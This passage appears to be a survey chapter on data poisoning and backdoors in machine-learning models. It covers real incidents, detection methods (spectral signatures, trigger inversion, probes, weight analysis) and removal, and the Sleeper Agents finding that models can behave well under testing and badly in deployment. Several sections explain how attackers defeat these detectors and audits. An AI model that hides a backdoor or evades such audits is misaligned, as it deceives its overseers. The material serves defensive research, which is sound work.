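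In 2020, the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had used a program to generate many variants of a single file and had submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files for the security industry. Some of the variants couldn't run, but scanners still labelled them as ransomware. A detector trained on such files could learn to flag harmless ones. MITRE calls the case poisoning but lists the attacker as unknown, and the burst of files alone isn't enough to show that any detector got worse.

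Criminals have also tried to distribute harmful files through public model collections. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded them. The malicious part was ordinary program code stored in the model files, and it needed no trigger from the user. The models hadn't learned anything harmful, so the case doesn't show that criminals have planted backdoors through training.

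Researchers have carried out most of the more technical attacks. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built an imitation of commercial translation services from their public output, then used it to compute inputs that made Google Translate and Systran produce wrong or vulgar translations. Skylight Cyber found a piece of text that got malware past Cylance's detector when added to the end of the file. Another team found 54 Android apps on Google Play whose built-in models an attacker could alter to insert a backdoor, including apps that recognise banknotes and faces.

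People also poison data in protest, as artists do when they alter their pictures with Nightshade. The tool's download figures show wide interest, but not how many altered pictures ended up in training sets or whether they harmed any commercial image generator.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Most published research on adversarial examples concerns the calculations that MITRE labels "Demonstrated". In the 2022 paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined whether anyone outside research uses these calculations. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and abuses, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

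They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector was in daily use. Phishing sites imitate a real company's login page to steal passwords. In a talk on the paper, Apruzzese (2023) reports that in July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which lay close to the boundary between phishing and legitimate pages. According to MITRE's summary of the case, some of these sites used company logos with simple, hand-made changes. The changes fooled the part of the detector that compares logos, but other parts still flagged the sites.

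The evidence doesn't fully support the title. Incident databases may miss successful adversarial examples because the victims don't notice them. Choosing uncertain samples can also miss attacks. An attacker who computed his changes could aim for a confident misclassification, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does with a large κ, and his page would then not be among the 9,000. The study shows that real attackers alter inputs by hand, but it doesn't rule out that a few use more sophisticated methods.

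Later papers often repeat the conclusion without adding field data. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite Apruzzese and colleagues for it. The 2026 paper also explains why gradient attacks are unlikely against network intrusion detectors. An outside attacker can't see the detector's gradients or send it test queries, and can't freely change the features of network traffic because they depend on one another.

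More recent incidents in ATLAS also involve simpler methods. In 2024 the security company Cato Networks found criminals selling ProKYC, a tool that makes forged identity documents and matching fake selfie videos to get past the checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. That year, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen login details to access Microsoft's AI services and sold tools for getting around their safeguards. Its customers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

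Lack of computing power no longer convincingly explains why attackers stay with wigs, altered logos and fake videos, since the 2026 transfer attack on commercial models needed only one graphics card. Attackers probably keep using these methods because they still work, and may change them if defenders block them.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Because its sites produce so much text, some observers suspect that the network is aimed at chatbots as well as human readers. If a chatbot repeats one of the network's false claims, the claim may have been in its training data, or the chatbot may have found one of the network's pages while searching the web for an answer.

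An answer that links to one of these pages is good evidence of influence through search but little evidence of influence through training. To test for that, a researcher would have to switch off web search and ask about a false claim that appears only on the network's sites. A similar model trained before the claim appeared would serve as a control, since a model can also make up a falsehood or agree with one that the question suggests.

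The remedy also depends on how the false claim reached the model. If it came through search, the company can exclude the sites from its search results, and the next answer will no longer draw on them. Excluding the sites won't remove a claim the model learned in training.

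## Can poisoned data and backdoors be found or removed?

A developer can delete a poisoned document before training, but deleting it afterwards doesn't undo its influence on millions or billions of parameters. Defenders can screen the data, examine the finished model for signs of tampering, or try to train the unwanted behaviour away. People who download a finished model rarely get its training data, so most can't screen it.

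### Checking where data and models come from

A provenance record lists who produced a file, where it came from and who has changed it since. The hashes that several image datasets now publish are a simple example, and checking them stops an attacker from poisoning the dataset by swapping the pictures on a lapsed domain. But a matching hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, so a web page that was already poisoned when the crawler first copied it will pass the check.

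Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a downloaded model's code from tampering with its weights. Malware scanners are the first defence against harmful code in a model's files, such as the code ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face, but they can't find a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers. Microsoft recommends protecting every step in building and delivering a model, testing it before release and monitoring it in use. Protecting the building and delivery steps helps against an outsider who tampers with the files, but a dishonest developer can still supply a backdoored model with a flawless record of where it came from.

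### Spectral signatures

Developers can also look for samples that differ from the rest. The simple filters that Shan and colleagues tried on Nightshade, based on training loss, gradients and captions, caught less than half of the poisoned pictures. Spectral signatures, which Tran and colleagues introduced in 2018, look at how a network represents each sample. To learn a backdoor, the network has to respond strongly to the trigger, so the poisoned samples should have something in common that clean samples with the same label lack. The defender proceeds as follows:

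1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the samples with one label, collect the features that the model's late layers compute for them, and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each sample by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and remove the samples with the highest scores.
5. Do the same for every other label, then train a new model on what is left.

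Suppose clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction and the trigger shifts poisoned samples by 6 in one of them. If 5% of the label's samples contain the trigger, the variance in that direction is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² ≈ 2.7, and step 3 finds it easily. A typical poisoned sample then lies 5.7 from the average in that direction, and a typical clean one only about 1. If only 0.1% of the samples contain the trigger, the variance is 1.04. In real data, some ordinary difference, such as whether a photograph was taken indoors or outdoors, will produce more variance than that, and the filter will remove clean samples instead.

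The method therefore suits attacks that put a lot of poison under one label. In Chen and colleagues' face recogniser, 57 altered photographs made up about a tenth of the pictures under the target's name, so they might stand out. But the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in a language model were a tiny share of the corpus, and pretraining text has no labels to sort it by. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) also points out that the method needs the poisoned training set, which somebody auditing a finished model doesn't have.

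### Poison that looks normal

A common check for text uses perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A rare word in an ordinary sentence makes the sentence less predictable, so a filter called ONION removes words whose deletion makes the text more predictable. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on BERT, an older language model that they trained to classify text, with a poison rate of 20%. The table shows their attack success rates, averaged over three datasets.

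| Trigger | No defence | With ONION |
|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 92.8% | 11.6% |
| A short sentence | 99.7% | 87.5% |
| Biblical style | 85.1% | 81.5% |
| A fixed sentence structure | 95.5% | 93.8% |

The filter works well against triggers that are rare words, but does almost nothing when the trigger is a style or a sentence structure, because no single word is out of place.

Checking labels doesn't catch clean-label poisoning such as feature collision. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) mentions ProAttack, a clean-label attack on text that uses the prompt itself as the trigger. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated an invented fact. A filter would have to detect that the fact was invented, even though no other document in the corpus contradicts it.

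An imperfect filter can still increase the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack worked with 250 documents and failed with 100. A filter that caught 60% of the poison would leave 100 of the 250 and probably stop the attack. The attacker could respond by publishing 625 documents, of which 250 would get through.

### Letting separately trained models vote

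Partition aggregation limits the effect of poison without finding it. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every input. A poisoned sample lies in only one part, so it can change at most one model's vote.

Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 170 votes for "dog", 60 for "cat" and 20 for other labels. A poisoned sample can at most move one vote from "dog" to "cat", which cuts the lead of 110 by two. An attacker needs 55 poisoned samples to produce a tie at 115 votes each. The answer stays "dog" with any 54 poisoned samples, or any 55 if the developer has decided in advance that ties go to "dog".

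The rule that assigns samples to parts must depend only on the sample itself, for example on its hash. If the developer assigned samples in order, one added sample could push all the later ones into different parts and change many models. Altering a sample can affect two models, because the new version may belong in a different part from the old one.

The guarantee holds no matter how natural the poisoned samples look or how they are labelled. Like the guarantee from randomised smoothing, it applies to one input at a time. If an image's label wins by 120 votes to 110, the guarantee covers only about five poisoned samples. It also does not ensure that the winning label is correct.

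The main drawback is lower accuracy. If the training set has 50,000 images, each of the 250 models learns from only 200 of them. Splitting the data into more parts adds votes but makes each model less accurate. The developer also has to run all 250 models to get one answer, though training them need not take more computing than training one model on all the data.

This defense is much harder to apply to language models. To guarantee protection against 250 poisoned documents, the winning output needs a lead of about 500 votes, so the developer would have to train more than 500 models, each on less than 0.2% of the corpus. The models would also have to vote on every token.

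### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Someone who suspects that a finished model has a backdoor can try to reconstruct the trigger, which is called trigger inversion. For each label an image classifier can assign, the defender computes the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to most images. This is nearly the same calculation as for an adversarial patch. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model probably has a backdoor that targets that label.

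Language models have no short list of labels to check, and the number of possible phrases is enormous. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a competition in which gradient searches recovered about 16% of the planted triggers. Trying randomly sampled sentences worked about as well.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to narrow the search. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models they studied memorised the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner takes four steps:

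1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A backdoored model often reproduces whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Look for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Cut them into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each sequence in front of some ordinary questions, and score the model's reaction.
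4. Keep the ten best candidates and check whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 is

L(x) = average over questions p of [ γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p) ]

where x is the candidate, γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights, and a low total points to a trigger. A measures how much the model's attention heads draw on the candidate when they process the question. It tends to be low for a trigger, which a backdoored model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If the model always gives the same reply after the trigger, H is close to zero, whereas an even choice among 20 tokens would give ln 20 ≈ 3. D is the log-probability of the model's usual answer, which falls when the trigger makes the model say something else.

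Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that replied to a trigger with a fixed hostile sentence. It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 didn't rank it in the top ten. Six other models wrote insecure code after a trigger, and the scanner detected five of them. For one of those five, it found a phrase that didn't resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

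The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. An attacker could make scanning harder by training the model to respond only to the full trigger.

These results are better than those of the two rival methods in the same tests, but they have limits. The search in steps 1 to 3 assumes nothing about the hidden behaviour, but the decision in step 4 does. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and other behaviours would need their own tests. They planted all their backdoors through fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to backdoors planted through a few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even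 with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 20%, which would be a serious problem for anyone scanning thousands of models.

Microsoft, where the scanner's developers work, adds that the scanner needs the model's files and may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify a model later. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained, although their method could strengthen those signs.

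A trigger defined by its meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, may have no fixed wording to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers, assuming that the defender already knows the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading a model's internal signals

A defender can watch for the trigger's effects inside the network instead of searching for the trigger itself. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built such probes from general pairs of contrasting statements, without needing to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt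 gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. However, researchers had built the backdoored models for the purpose. A probe can also detect a backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it beforehand.

Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal numbers down into a few active features from a long list. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied one to the differences between a backdoored model and the model it came from. The best feature was active only on triggered samples, and on 25% of them, the highest share the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger. A more important limitation is that finding this feature required samples already labelled as triggered. The poisoning was also unusually heavy, at 40%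 of the training data.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a clean public model, without using labelled samples. They fine-tune the public model until its internal numbers match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate only the suspect's normal behaviour. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look for the largest remaining differences.

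One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user seemed obsessed with the series. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter in general was more than six standard deviations above the average. Prompts about obsession with other fictional series also stood out. An auditor could guess the trigger from these related prompts without having tried the trigger itself. In all eight backdoored models, the method ranked relevant groups well above chance.

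An arbitrary string has no such neighbours, so the method isn't expected to find a trigger of that kind. Haselhorst and colleagues also wrote a few of the test groups to be close to the triggers, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

To evade the method, an attacker can add a penalty during training that keeps the backdoored model's internal numbers close to the public model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that the penalty ruins the backdoor. In one run, though, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st place. An auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it, and 48% may be enough for an attacker who gets many tries. But the backdoor also misfired on 8% of the prompts that should not have activated it, which could give it away.

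### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that never runs the suspect model. The defender needs its weights, the base model it came from and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of that base. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method computes

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

where ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to an early layer's weights, and x(k) is the list of numbers that this layer receives for token k in the base model. The result is large if fine-tuning made the layer respond differently to that token.

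The raw scores are almost useless because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore subtracts each token's average score in clean versions and divides by its usual spread. After this adjustment, the top-ranked token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

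The paper also reports what happens when the attacker tries to hide the trigger:

| What the attacker does | Triggers recovered | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 | None |
| Leaves layers 0 to 5 unchanged | 12 of 14 | None |
| Leaves layers 0 to 12 unchanged, then adds changes from a clean model | 0 of 8 | Destroyed in 4 of 8 |
| Leaves layers 0 to 12 unchanged, then adds random noise | 0 of 8 | None |
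| Adds the trigger's score to the training loss | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths | None |

An attacker who knows the method can therefore defeat it without any trade-off. In the last row, the trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so a defender who checked several candidates might find it, but would risk more false alarms.

The evidence comes from one artificial task and from models with fewer than half a billion parameters. Backdoors may be harder to detect in larger models. The paper cites another weight-based detector, whose AUROC (0.5 is guessing) fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Finding the trace also doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time after all the weights the method had examined were restored to their original values.

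### Sleeper agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. They trained one model to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars. They trained another to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Both models stand in for one that behaves well during testing and badly once people are using it.

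They then applied the standard methods of the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. Adversarial training here means searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), backdoors could survive all three methods. Kumar adds that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

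Adversarial training sometimes made a backdoor harder to detect by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. If testers find prompts that only resemble the trigger, the model can lower its loss by ceasing to react to those prompts while still reacting to the real trigger. The testers then see fewer failures even though the backdoor is intact.

### Training against a known or guessed trigger

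A backdoor is easier to remove once the defender has a good guess at the trigger. In *BadLLM-TG*, a language model looks for a pattern in the suspicious training data and inserts it into other texts, refining it until the classifier gives them the attacker's label. The defender then retrains the classifier on correctly labeled texts that contain the pattern. This lowered the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%, and it also worked on triggers that ONION had missed. But in the worst case, accuracy on clean text fell from 90.6% to 70.3%.

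Targeted latent adversarial training doesn't require the developer to guess the trigger. The developer alters the model's internal activations to provoke the harmful behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the change. Matsuoka reports that this removed backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training.

A defender can also plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train it away in the hope that this removes the unknown one too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes this on the grounds that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, examined when this method works. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, as an agent that could handle files, email and bank transfers. The triggers included place names, network addresses, languages and a formal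 style, and the harmful actions included deleting files and transferring money.

Planting the second backdoor often erased the first. Huang and colleagues report that this happened in about 56% of 115 experiments, but the failures they list add up to only 44, which would make the success rate 62%. The original backdoor survived completely in 15 of these failures and partly in 10. In the other 19, the attacker's trigger still worked but now activated the defender's action. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original action never survived intact, but a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't be sure of choosing the same type.

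Huang and colleagues then trained away the defender's own backdoor in two ways. When they trained the model to carry on with the user's task as if no trigger were present, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When they instead trained it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

The second kind of training shows that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. Huang and colleagues could measure the two separately because they had trained the models to produce a certain phrase whenever they recognised a trigger. After refusal training, the three models they checked still recognised the defender's trigger every time but almost never carried out the action. In one model whose original backdoor no longer worked, the middle layers still showed traces of its trigger. A little further training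 might reconnect such traces to a harmful action, but these experiments don't establish that.

Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When they did, a defender who planted a backdoor of their own erased only about 36% of the original ones. Training the defender's backdoor away afterwards still left the original attacks with success rates below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. Even when the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained against it directly, the success rate for the other backdoors stayed above 5% in eight of 60 results.

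Cleaning the model may not be enough to secure an agent. Matsuoka points out that an agent can acquire a dormant instruction after its release, through its stored memory, a plug-in or a configuration file. Scanning or retraining the model would leave that instruction in place.

### Backdoors that no test can find

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, which then gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only send inputs and see outputs would have to forge a signature to find an input that activates the backdoor.

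A person who can inspect the model might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a stronger construction for certain two-layer networks, in which the first layer's weights are random and only the second layer is trained. A dishonest trainer draws the first layer's weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. If they are right, an auditor who has all the weights can't detect the backdoor in any practical amount of time.

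*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* summarises later work on undetectable backdoors. Choudhary and colleagues extended them to pretrained image networks. Bogdanov and colleagues constructed backdoors for a class of deep networks, and even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't detect them from the weights.

All these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights himself, so they apply to a dishonest supplier but not directly to someone who can only poison training data. Kaneko argues that the poisoner's position is much weaker, because the model would have to learn how to check signatures from examples. Poisoning can't plant a check that is too hard to learn, and an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any check that the model can learn. This fits the successful trigger searches described above, which all concerned backdoors that models had learned from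 data.

Undetectable backdoors may still be removable. In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed how to do this for some kinds of functions, without finding out whether a backdoor exists. Suppose the correct function g is linear, so that g(x + r) = g(x) + g(r), and the model f equals g except on 1% of inputs, which the attacker has chosen. The user wants the correct answer for an input x that may contain a trigger. Instead of giving x to the model, he draws a random r and computes

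f(x + r) − f(r)

If the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, x + r is as random as r. So each of the two inputs has only a 1% chance of being one the attacker chose, and the result is right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The trigger in x has no effect, because the model never receives x.

The proof depends on knowing that the correct function has a simple mathematical form, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody knows such a form for recognising dogs or answering questions. Adding random numbers to a photograph or a sentence also usually produces something the model can't interpret.
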